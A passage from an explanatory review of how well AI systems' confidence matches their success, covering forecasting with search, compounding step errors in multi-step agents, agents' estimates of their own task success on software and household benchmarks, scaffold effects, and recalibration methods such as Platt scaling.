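Forecasting offers a direct comparison with and without search for larger models. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, 150 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The models estimated probabilities at five points in each market's life, and the search tool returned only pages from before the date of the forecast. The measure was the *Brier skill score*:

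skill = 1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score).

A score of zero means the model forecast as well as the market price, and higher scores are better. Search raised every model's overall score, by 0.14 to 0.59, but lowered the score in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time. The largest gains generally came just before a market closed, when recent news was most informative.

The effect of search depended more on the subject than on the timing. Search helped all ten models with economic and sports questions but made seven of them worse on politics. GPT-5.2's Brier score on political questions was about equal to the market's without search and 48% higher with it. The skill score mixes calibration with discrimination, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so small differences in one category may be noise. Still, the political results show that search can worsen a leading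 model's probabilities on one subject even when it helps the model overall.

Like longer reasoning, outside evidence improves the calibration of an overconfident system when it raises accuracy more than it raises confidence. Relevant passages usually do this. Code execution can also do this if the model uses code well, because it exposes some errors. When evidence is missing or contradictory, calibration depends on whether the system lowers its confidence enough, and most of the systems tested here don't.

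An overall calibration figure can hide that failure. In the example with 100 questions, the system answers 66 correctly, 60 from passages and 6 from memory. If it states 66% every time, it is calibrated overall, but it is 9 points too cautious when it finds an answer and 36 points too confident when the search fails. If users start asking about products that the manuals rarely cover, the search might fail on 60 questions instead of 20. If accuracy stays at 75% for found answers and 30% for answers from memory, overall accuracy falls to 48%, and a stated confidence of 66% is 18 points too high. A system that states 75% and 30% for the two kinds of answer stays calibrated.

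## Can a task's chance of success be computed from confidence in each step?

An agent that browses the web or edits files may take dozens of steps, and people often estimate its chance of success by multiplying the success rates of the steps. If each of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time, this method gives the whole task a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of success. tianpan.co's *The Compound Accuracy Problem* (2026) lists many such estimates and calls them optimistic. According to Fortune (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps "compounds like compound interest".

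The calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that an agent never recovers from an error. If only the second assumption holds, the task's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. It is 95% if all 20 steps fail on the same 5% of runs, and 0% if each step fails on a different 5%, because every run then contains a failure.

### Calibrated steps and a miscalibrated task

Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of calibration for agents. One is *step-level calibration*, which applies the usual definition to single steps, so that a fraction p of the steps taken with confidence p succeed.

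*Trajectory-level calibration* concerns the agent's whole run, or trajectory. After each step, the system estimates the probability that the task will succeed, and the estimate must satisfy

Pr(task succeeds | estimate after step t = r) = r,

for every t separately, among the trajectories that get that far. If all steps were pooled, estimates that are too low early in a run could cancel out ones that are too high later.

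Their counterexample shows that calibrated confidence in each step doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Suppose a task has two steps that must both succeed, and a single hidden coin toss decides whether each one does. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each step is calibrated. The product is 25%, but the task succeeds 50% of the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, 50% is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but the task never succeeds.

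For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the exact answer is

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the probability that both succeed is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.855, compared with 0.81 if the steps are independent. Positive correlation raises the task's success rate because it concentrates the failures in fewer runs.

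When a task needs two steps to both succeed, positively correlated errors make it less likely to fail. They make a system with a backup more likely to fail, because it fails only if both parts fail. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) measured correlated errors in two steps that each failed 5% of the time. The correlation lowered the chance of at least one failure from 9.75% to 8.33%, but raised the chance of two failures from 0.25% to 1.67%. With more than two steps, positive correlation between pairs of steps can raise or lower the chance of at least one failure. The paper constructs a case in which every pair is positively correlated, yet the chance of at least one failure is 96%, compared with 87.5% for independent steps.

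The correlation can be very strong when the same model performs every step. In 18,000 missions where one agent handed its work to another, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) found that two copies of the same model both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If each copy succeeded 90% of the time, with that much overlap both would succeed in about 89.5% of missions, compared with 81% if their failures were independent.

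*Beyond pass@1* (2026) claims that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail exponentially more often than independent errors would. Its formula can't hold in general, because it gives a failure probability above 100% once the task is long enough. Errors do often cause further errors, but this doesn't make the product of the steps' success rates too high. Suppose the first step succeeds 90% of the time, and the second succeeds 90% of the time after a success but only 50% of the time after a failure. The second step's overall success rate is 86%, so the product is 77%. The task's actual chance of success is higher, at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, because the extra failures all occur in runs where the first step had already failed.

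Long tasks can still fail more often than results on short ones would suggest, because the steps may get harder. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B 100 chains of simple arithmetic, eight times each. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop between 48 and 96 steps. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. These are small models on an artificial task, but the result suggests that raising a 95% success rate measured on short tasks to the 20th power could overestimate the chance of success on a task 20 times as long.

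### The product that always works

One product is exact no matter how the steps depend on each other. Let qₜ be the probability that step t succeeds *given that all earlier steps succeeded*. If the task succeeds only when every step does, the chain rule of probability gives

Pr(task succeeds) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T.

Suppose half of all 20-step tasks are easy, with a 99% success rate at every step, and half are hard, with a 91% rate. A system that states 95% confidence at every step is calibrated at the step level, and multiplying its confidences gives a 36% chance of completing the task. But easy tasks succeed 82% of the time and hard ones 15%, so the average success rate is 48%. The longer a run goes without errors, the more likely the task is easy, so qₜ, the chance that step t succeeds given that all earlier steps did, rises from 95% at the first step to 97.7% at the last. Multiplying these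 values gives 48%.

Lin and colleagues prove a bound on the error of the ordinary product, which uses each step's overall success rate pₜ:

|Pr(task succeeds) − p₁p₂…p_T| ≤ Σ |qₜ − pₜ|.

The product's error is at most the sum, over every step after the first, of how much an error-free record up to that point changes the step's chance of success. For the two 90% steps with ρ = 0.5, q₂ is 95%, so the bound is 5 percentage points and the actual error is 4.5. Developers can estimate every term from labelled runs. Each change equals the correlation between the step's success and an error-free record, multiplied by a factor that grows as such records become rarer. Longer tasks have fewer error-free records, so the bound weakens quickly with length. For 20 steps at 90%, correlations of about 0.13 are enough to push it above 100 percentage points, where it no longer rules anything out.

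The bound also applies only to the steps' true success rates, but a system usually multiplies its stated confidence in each step, so small amounts of overconfidence compound. If an agent states 98% confidence in steps that succeed 95% of the time, its product over 20 steps is 67% instead of 36%.

Lin and colleagues separated the two sources of error by giving Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct chains of four unrelated questions and counting a chain as successful only if all four answers were right. When the questions were school mathematics problems answered in one conversation, the product of the stated confidences averaged 84%, the product of the actual accuracies was 37%, and 42% of the chains succeeded. So overconfidence raised the estimate by 47 percentage points, while ignoring the dependence between answers lowered it by only 5.

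### What counts as a successful step?

Computing a task's chance of success from confidence in each step requires a way to judge whether a step succeeded. The natural way is to check whether it met its immediate goal, such as a search returning a relevant page or an edit doing what the agent intended. But a step can meet its immediate goal and still ruin the task, for instance if the agent deletes a file that it will need later.

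The alternative is to count a step as successful only if the task can still be completed afterwards. Under this definition, the task succeeds exactly when every step does. In the second coin example, the first step always counts as a failure, because the second step will fail even when the first reaches its local goal. Calibrated confidence in the first step is therefore 0%, which makes the product of the step confidences 0% as well.

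Lin and colleagues' conclusion that this label removes the problem holds only if each confidence is also conditional on the task having been completable before the step. In the first coin example, both steps still succeed half the time under the new label, so confidences of 50% in each are calibrated but multiply to 25%. The correct factors are 50% for the first step and 100% for the second, given that the first succeeded. *RoboVerify* (2026) uses a similar label for robots recovering from failures. It counts a round of action as reliable if the round keeps the robot on a path to its goal, then multiplies the rounds' probabilities as if the rounds were independent.

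However, nobody can observe the new label during the run. Knowing whether a task can still be completed is nearly the same as knowing its chance of success, which the product of the step confidences was supposed to provide.

Even after a run, it is hard to label an error as decisive or unrecoverable. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would have turned failure into success if the rest of the run had then gone correctly, which depends on a run that never took place. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, uses "unrecoverable" to mean only that the agent was not seen to recover from the error.

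Which step counts as the cause of a failure also depends on the definition used. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the AI model Claude to trace failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In 37 of 88 runs, that error came before the step that human annotators had marked as decisive.

### Retries and survivors

Agents that retry or replan can complete a task even after a step fails. If an agent repairs four fifths of its errors, a 5% failure rate per step becomes 1%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found errors in the process of 36.9% of research agents' successful trajectories.

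However, recovery is less reliable than this suggests. Wang and colleagues found that 72% of 95 failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. They studied only failed runs, so their figures leave out cases in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered.

Lin and colleagues tracked agents through both successful and failed episodes in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. A built-in planner gives the number of steps remaining to the goal, so they could tell when an action had moved the agent further away. In episodes with such an error, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B got back to their earlier distance from the goal about 60% of the time after the first one, but completed the task only 10% and 8% of the time, respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the steps used up in recovering. Task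 difficulty may explain part of the low completion rate, since harder tasks would produce both more errors and more failures.

Retries also change which agents are still running at a late step. These are mostly agents with easy tasks if errors end a run, as in the 99% and 91% example, but mostly agents that are struggling if success ends it. In ALFWorld, Qwen finished the easiest type of task in 16 steps on average and succeeded 97% of the time. The hardest type took 46 steps on average and succeeded 14% of the time, so an estimate fitted to typical early steps would be far too high for the agents left at step 45.

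This selection has misled attempts to infer how risk changes during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour ones. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length can't establish this. The same curve can come from a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, or from tasks whose failure rate rises as the agent proceeds.

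### Modelling how uncertainty spreads

Several methods try to replace the simple product of step confidences with a model of how uncertainty passes from one step to the next. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes two of them. SAUP gives more weight to uncertainty at steps that matter more in the current situation. Its weighted total is a risk score, so it needs recalibration before anyone can read it as a probability. UProp separates uncertainty arising at the current step from uncertainty inherited from earlier steps, which it estimates by sampling alternative courses of action.

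Other methods produce probabilities directly. Lin and colleagues review one that uses a Bayesian network, a graph of conditional probabilities that links whether each stage is correct to whether later stages are correct. The method estimates the chance of failure and which stage is probably at fault.

Another treats the run as a Markov chain, in which an agent moves between a few states until it succeeds or fails. Suppose an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing at each step and a 10% chance of getting into trouble. An agent in trouble has a 30% chance of getting back on track and a 20% chance of failing for good. Otherwise, each stays where it is. If r and s are the chances of eventual success from the two states, then

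r = 0.1 + 0.8r + 0.1s and s = 0.3r + 0.5s,

which gives r = 71% and s = 43%. This model includes recovery and doesn't need a fixed number of steps. But it assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past, and an agent with an unnoticed error will look as if it is on track. Lin and colleagues did not test any of these methods in their own experiments, so their results don't show which of them improves on the product. A different approach, which *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) takes, estimates confidence from features of the whole trajectory.

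### How strongly are step errors linked in practice?

Direct measurements are scarce. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that agents seemed to be misled by their own earlier mistakes in roughly 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks, but cautions that judging individual steps on these tasks is subjective.

In the chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found correlations close to zero in three of four conditions. In the fourth, where mathematics problems were answered in one conversation, the correlation was 0.09, only just statistically distinguishable from zero. Low correlations are unsurprising because no question depended on an earlier answer.

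ALFWorld is a better test, since each action changes what the agent can do next. Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between a step's success and an error-free record up to that point. They compared repeated attempts at the same game, so that differences in difficulty between games would not inflate the result:

| What counts as a successful step | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
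| The agent gets no further from the goal | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| The action is one the simulation allows | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| The agent makes progress towards the goal | 0.40 | 0.27 |

All six correlations are positive, although the 0.02 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Changing the definition of success changes Qwen's correlation tenfold, so a figure for "step-error correlation" means little unless the definition is stated.

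Even the weakest correlation made the product of step success rates too low over many steps. Under the first definition, multiplying Qwen's step success rates gave an estimate that 49% of episodes would be free of errors after 20 steps, but the true share was 62%. After 50 steps, the estimate was 14% and the true share was 27%. An episode without errors is not the same as a completed task. The measurements come from one simulated environment and two small models, and Lin and colleagues found no comparable measurements for other agents in the literature they reviewed.

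## Can agents tell whether they will succeed?

A developer can ask an agent for the probability that the whole task will succeed, instead of combining its confidence in separate steps. An estimate made before the work helps the developer decide whether to start. An estimate made during the work could show when to stop or call in a person, and one made afterwards could show which results need checking.

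In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of an agent's chance of success before, during and after its work. Agents using GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of hard software problems. The required changes average 107 lines across four files, and automatic tests decide whether a solution works. For each attempt, a second agent using the same model made these estimates. It could read files but not run the tests. Before the work, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the run so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished *patch*, the set of changes to the code.

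| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After a quarter of the run | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| After half | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| After three quarters | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |

The reviews of finished patches overestimated success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks put it below 30%.

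Seeing the patch didn't noticeably help the models tell successes from failures, even though a reviewer who sees the patch has more information than one who sees only the task. The AUROC was 0.62 before the work and 0.58 afterwards for GPT, 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini, and 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude. None of these differences is statistically significant, because each model solved only 22 to 35 tasks. Claude's 95% confidence intervals run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. The study therefore doesn't establish that seeing a patch makes the estimates worse.

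Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in a web browser. Before the work began, the estimated chance of success was 45%, because the agent would have to know the setting's exact internal name without being able to look it up. The reviewer of the finished patch found the logic sound and gave it an 82% chance of success, but the patch failed.

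As the agents worked, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Gemini's estimates became somewhat better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64 over the run.

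This doubt still improved calibration. GPT's ECE was 0.19 three quarters of the way through the work, compared with 0.42 afterwards, although its AUROC at the three-quarter point was only 0.53. When an agent fails most of its tasks, anything that lowers its confidence brings its average confidence closer to its success rate, whether or not the doubt falls on the tasks it will fail. Stating each model's overall success rate for every task would have given a Brier score of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' best scores before or after the work were worse, at 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

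### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

An ordinary reviewer tends to look for signs that a patch is right, so Kaddour and colleagues tried a prompt that told the reviewer to search for and report bugs, overlooked cases and gaps before estimating the chance of success. In one task, a library catalogue failed to show a certain book identifier, and the patch added it to a list of fields to fetch. The patch failed, but the ordinary reviewer had given this small, tidy change an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the identifier again and gave the patch 25%.

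| Ordinary review → bug-finding review | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.24 |
| AUROC | 0.58 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.57 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Drop in confidence, working patches | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Drop in confidence, failed patches | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |

The prompt reduced ECE for all three models, but the last two rows suggest that it did so in different ways. GPT's confidence fell by almost the same amount for working and failed patches, so its estimates became lower but no more informative. Recalibration is an easier way to lower them. Platt scaling of GPT's ordinary reviews reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. With an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated estimates do little to distinguish working patches from failed ones, and most must be fairly close to 35%.

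Gemini's and Claude's confidence fell more for failed patches than for working ones, as it should in a useful review. If this effect is real, no recalibration map could reproduce it, but the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). Bug-finding reviews also cost more, at $0.52 per task against $0.23. Taking the lower of GPT's estimates from before and after the work gave an ECE of 0.32, almost as good as with the bug-finding prompt.

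Consulting several models didn't solve the problem either. Before the work began, the three models agreed on whether success was more likely than failure for 87% of tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so when the models agreed, all three must nearly always have expected success. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on only 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were right.

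Models might also overrate patches they wrote themselves, but this can't explain their overconfidence in general. In a small test with 25 tasks, GPT and Gemini were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own. Both also rated GPT's patches higher. GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. This may be because GPT's patches were better.

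### Estimates after every step

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after every tool call. Five OpenAI and five Claude models attempted 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per task. All ten were overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC, but they also slowly gained confidence on tasks they went on to fail. By the late steps, their AUROC was lower than at the start. AUROC rose during the work for most of the OpenAI models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

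Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during the work, while Barkan and colleagues often found that it rose. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who gave the estimate. In the study by Barkan and colleagues, the agent judged its own work in the middle of the same conversation. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, a separate agent, prompted to look for signs of confusion, read the record. This difference may matter because the earlier experiments on ownership bias showed that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same runs.

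Lin and colleagues propose a measure for estimates of this kind, the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE). It pairs every estimate in a run with the run's final outcome and computes the ordinary ECE over all the pairs. A run with 30 steps contributes 30 estimates that share one outcome. Long runs therefore count for more, and computing a confidence interval requires resampling whole runs rather than single estimates.

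Pooling the steps also allows errors in opposite directions to cancel out, so Lin and colleagues recommend reporting the *signed gap* as well. This is the average estimate at a given stage minus the success rate of the runs that reached it. They tested four models. Two answered 300 HotpotQA questions by looking up articles, with at most six steps, and two did household tasks in ALFWorld with at most 50:

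| Model and task | Successful runs | TC-ECE | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −9.6 points | +28.6 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +24.5 points | +60.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −11.7 points | +42.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +30.1 points | +83.2 points |

All four models were badly overconfident late in their runs, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 estimates. The two Qwen models were underconfident at first, and their pooled scores don't show how overconfident they later became. Isotonic regression on the pooled estimates of Qwen2.5-32B lowered its TC-ECE to an apparently excellent 0.028 but left the late gaps almost unchanged. A monitor that used these recalibrated estimates would still overestimate the chance of success late in a run, when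 stopping a failing run matters most.

An agent can become overconfident late in a run just by not lowering its estimate enough as the search continues. At the first step, Qwen2.5-32B put its chance of success at 49% on average, and 66% of its runs succeeded. At the sixth step the average was still 45%, but only 2 of the 15 runs that had lasted that long succeeded.

Lin and colleagues compared the agents with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. They left out the run's final length, which would make the baseline look better, because it isn't known during the run and partly reveals the outcome. On HotpotQA, for example, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of six-step runs.

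Whether agents predict their own success better than a step-counting baseline depends on the task. In ALFWorld, where successful runs tend to finish early, the baseline did much better, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B's estimates. It was also better calibrated, though that comparison is partly unfair because the baseline learned from labelled runs and the agents did not. Recalibrating the agents' estimates largely closed the calibration gap, but the recalibrated estimates still ranked successes and failures worse than the step number did. On HotpotQA, Gemini's runs were nearly all short, so the step number was almost useless for telling successes from failures (AUROC 0.495), and Gemini's own estimates ranked them better. For Qwen2.5-32B, the difference was too small to be sure of.

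Llama's estimates ranked runs worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. They averaged about 60% early on and must have averaged at least 83% in the last ten steps, since the gap can't be larger than the estimate. Only runs that haven't yet succeeded reach those steps, so the highest estimates belonged mostly to failing runs. Isotonic regression turned the estimates into an effectively constant 11%, the share of all estimates that came from successful runs. This reduced the TC-ECE to almost zero, but the estimates could no longer distinguish one run from another.

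An agent can be overconfident about completing a task but underconfident about its next action. In the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its chance of completing the task by 42 points, but underestimated by 31 points how often its actions would avoid taking it further from the goal. Confidence in single actions also gave no early warning. The two ALFWorld agents were on average 86% and 84% confident in the first action that took them further from the goal.

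A good AUROC over all steps may not show that an agent can foresee failure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) lists three reasons why an agent's confidence might be higher in successful runs: the task is easy, the attempt is going well, or the run is near its end. Only the second requires the agent to judge its own attempt. For Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52 in ALFWorld, 0.58 in TextWorld (text adventure games) and 0.46 in WebShop (a simulated online shop). A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80.

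Hathidara isolates foresight by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task at the same step, which controls for difficulty and timing. Even an agent that had learned from outcomes was better at recognising which tasks it would fail than at telling a good attempt from a bad one. The first ability may be enough for a developer deciding which tasks to give an agent, but someone who wants to stop a run that has gone wrong needs the second.

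### Do newer models or experience help?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents did 165 GAIA tasks, which require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times and rated their confidence after finishing.

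Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and the Claude models did particularly well on both benchmarks. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. One possible reason is that an agent's calibration can improve without the agent getting better at telling which tasks it will complete. Suppose an agent always states 90% confidence. If its accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, its ECE falls from 0.50 to 0.20, but its AUROC stays at 0.5. Newer models are also more accurate, so this may explain part of their better calibration.

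Errors in a benchmark can make agents look overconfident when they aren't. An earlier audit found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Calibration looked clearly better on these than on the full set. Suppose an agent is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence, but the benchmark wrongly rejects one in six of its correct solutions. Its measured accuracy is then 75%, and it appears to be overconfident by 15 percentage points.

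Randomness also limits how well any agent can predict a single attempt. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeeded at a task on one attempt and failed on another, even though the researchers set the sampling temperature to zero where they could. If every task had a 35% chance of success, an agent that knew its chances perfectly would state 35% each time, and its AUROC would be 0.5. In the SWE-bench Pro study, the agents' predictions before starting work were poor at separating successes from failures, and some of this may reflect randomness rather than a lack of self-knowledge. Randomness doesn't explain the agents' overconfidence, because the average prediction of an agent that knew its chances would still match its average success rate.

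Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on single-step tasks, asking them to predict whether they could write each of 1,140 Python functions from BigCodeBench before they tried. All the models overestimated their success, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

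The researchers then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, keeping the earlier contracts and their results in the conversation. An accepted contract earned $1 if the code worked and cost $1 if it didn't. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average.

Every model still predicted success more than half of the time at the ninth contract. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half of the offers and made money, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned about nothing. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, which suggests that they lost money because those estimates were too high, not because they ignored them.

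### Is the scaffold or the task to blame?

Most of these agents were overconfident, but the agent loop may not be the cause. Almost no study runs the same model on the same tasks with and without the loop. Barkan and colleagues, for instance, used short functions for the single-step test and repairs to large programs for the agents, so both the loop and the task difficulty changed.

Task difficulty alone could produce the difference. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every task. If it gets 65% of the short functions and 35% of the repairs right, it is overconfident by 5 points on the functions and 35 on the repairs, even if the loop has no effect on its confidence. Difficulty likely has some effect of this kind, because models tend to be more overconfident on harder questions even without a scaffold.

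Researchers can compare a model with and without its loop on questions it can attempt either way, such as the factual and mathematical questions that Xuan and colleagues used to test search and code execution. This comparison doesn't work for many agent tasks. A model that can't open or edit files will fail nearly every software repair, so predicting its failure would be trivial. For longer tasks, researchers can keep the loop and change one part at a time.

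The bug-finding prompt provides a comparison of this kind. With the same model, tasks and patches, the new instructions lowered average confidence by 12 to 15 points. So at least one part of the scaffold, the prompt that asks for the estimate, clearly affects calibration. The other studies offer less evidence on this. Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold per benchmark and warn that others could give qualitatively different results.

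Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, come closest to separating the effects of the scaffold from those of the task. Their agents had to find and operate specialist scientific models, for example to predict how RNA molecules fold or to estimate from images how far away galaxies are. The researchers varied the model, the time limit, the information in the prompt, the use of reasoning and the instructions to check the work. They ran all 432 combinations five times on each of four tasks. In some of these conditions, the agents also had to predict their score.

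The error is the agent's predicted score minus its actual score, divided by the gap between the specialist model's score and the language model's score when working alone. On average, the agents overestimated their scores. Reasoning made almost no difference to the error, but more information about how to use the specialist model reduced it, most of all when the prompt contained a complete recipe. The recipe helped partly because it made the result easier to predict. In the galaxy task, every completed run that had the recipe reached the specialist's score.

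Telling agents to check their work barely changed what they did, and in about three quarters of the runs they checked only the format of the answer. A tool that scored the current answer against the correct solution had a much larger effect. On the three tasks where the specialist was better than the language model, the tool cut the average overestimate from 0.093 to 0.002 for the medium-sized Qwen3.5 model and from 0.073 to 0.026 for Step-3.7-Flash. An agent with such a tool hardly has to predict anything, since it can repeat the score it just saw. In practice, a developer could offer only a weaker check, such as a set of examples with known answers. Wiedmann and colleagues did not test how much of the benefit would remain with a weaker check.

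These results don't measure calibration in the usual sense, because the agents predicted a score rather than a probability of success. The averages can also hide overestimates and underestimates that cancel out. But the results show that changing the information and tools around a model can change how much it overestimates itself, even when the model and tasks stay the same. The error also differs between models. In the same scaffold and on the same three tasks, the largest Qwen3.5 model overestimated its score by 0.092, while Claude Sonnet 5 underestimated its own by 0.016.

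The fourth task, a set of 152 multiple-choice questions on astronomy, almost provided the missing comparison. The language model could answer them by itself with 97% accuracy. The agents used the specialist supplied for the task in 99.8% of runs, although it was only 67% accurate, and their average accuracy was 69%. The scaffold therefore made the system much less accurate than the model alone. The medium-sized model's predictions were only 4 to 5 points too high on average, so they seem to have accounted for most of this loss. Wiedmann and colleagues didn't ask the model to predict its score without the scaffold, so the scaffold's effect on calibration is unknown.

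Until someone runs that comparison, a calibration figure for an agent describes only the combination of model, scaffold and tasks tested. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) conclude in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that developers should measure the exact configuration they deploy and retest the affected parts whenever they change the prompt, model or tools.

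## How can a deployed system be made calibrated?

A developer who finds that a deployed system is miscalibrated can intervene at several points. The least invasive remedy corrects only the confidence number that users see. Others correct for the way the system chose its answer, compute a new confidence from the record of the whole run, or retrain the model. Changing the prompt can also help, as it did with the bug-finding reviews, but the developer can't control how far it moves the confidence.

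### Recalibrating the final output

Forecasting systems are a good test of the first remedy because they combine search, repeated runs and rules for merging answers, and they output probabilities that can later be checked against what happened. Each probability is the chance that something happens in the world, rather than the chance that an answer is correct. A forecaster is therefore overconfident if its probabilities are too close to 0% or 100%, and underconfident if they are too close to 50%.

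Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor agent then reads their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. The last step is a fixed correction:

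ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = √3 × ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is Platt scaling with *a* = √3 and *b* = 0. It raises the odds to the power 1.73, so 60% becomes 67%, 85% becomes 95%, and 50% stays the same. Alur and colleagues took the constant from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts to avoid fitting it to their test questions.

On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of future events, the correction improved the Brier score of the averaged forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Constants learned from other questions in the same benchmark gave 0.1071, and constants learned from a different benchmark gave 0.1104. The median forecast of a panel of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, scored 0.1110, so the correction moved the system from slightly behind the panel to slightly ahead, though the lead is not statistically significant. The paper reports the same 0.1076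 for the corrected plain average and for the complete system, so it is unclear how much the supervisor adds once the correction is applied.

Alur and colleagues think the forecasts needed stretching because training on human preferences teaches language models to hedge. Averaging is another possible cause. As the example with two yes-or-no models showed, the average of several calibrated forecasts is too cautious if the forecasters have different information, as ten agents would if they ran different searches. If averaging is the main cause, the same correction should make single forecasts worse.

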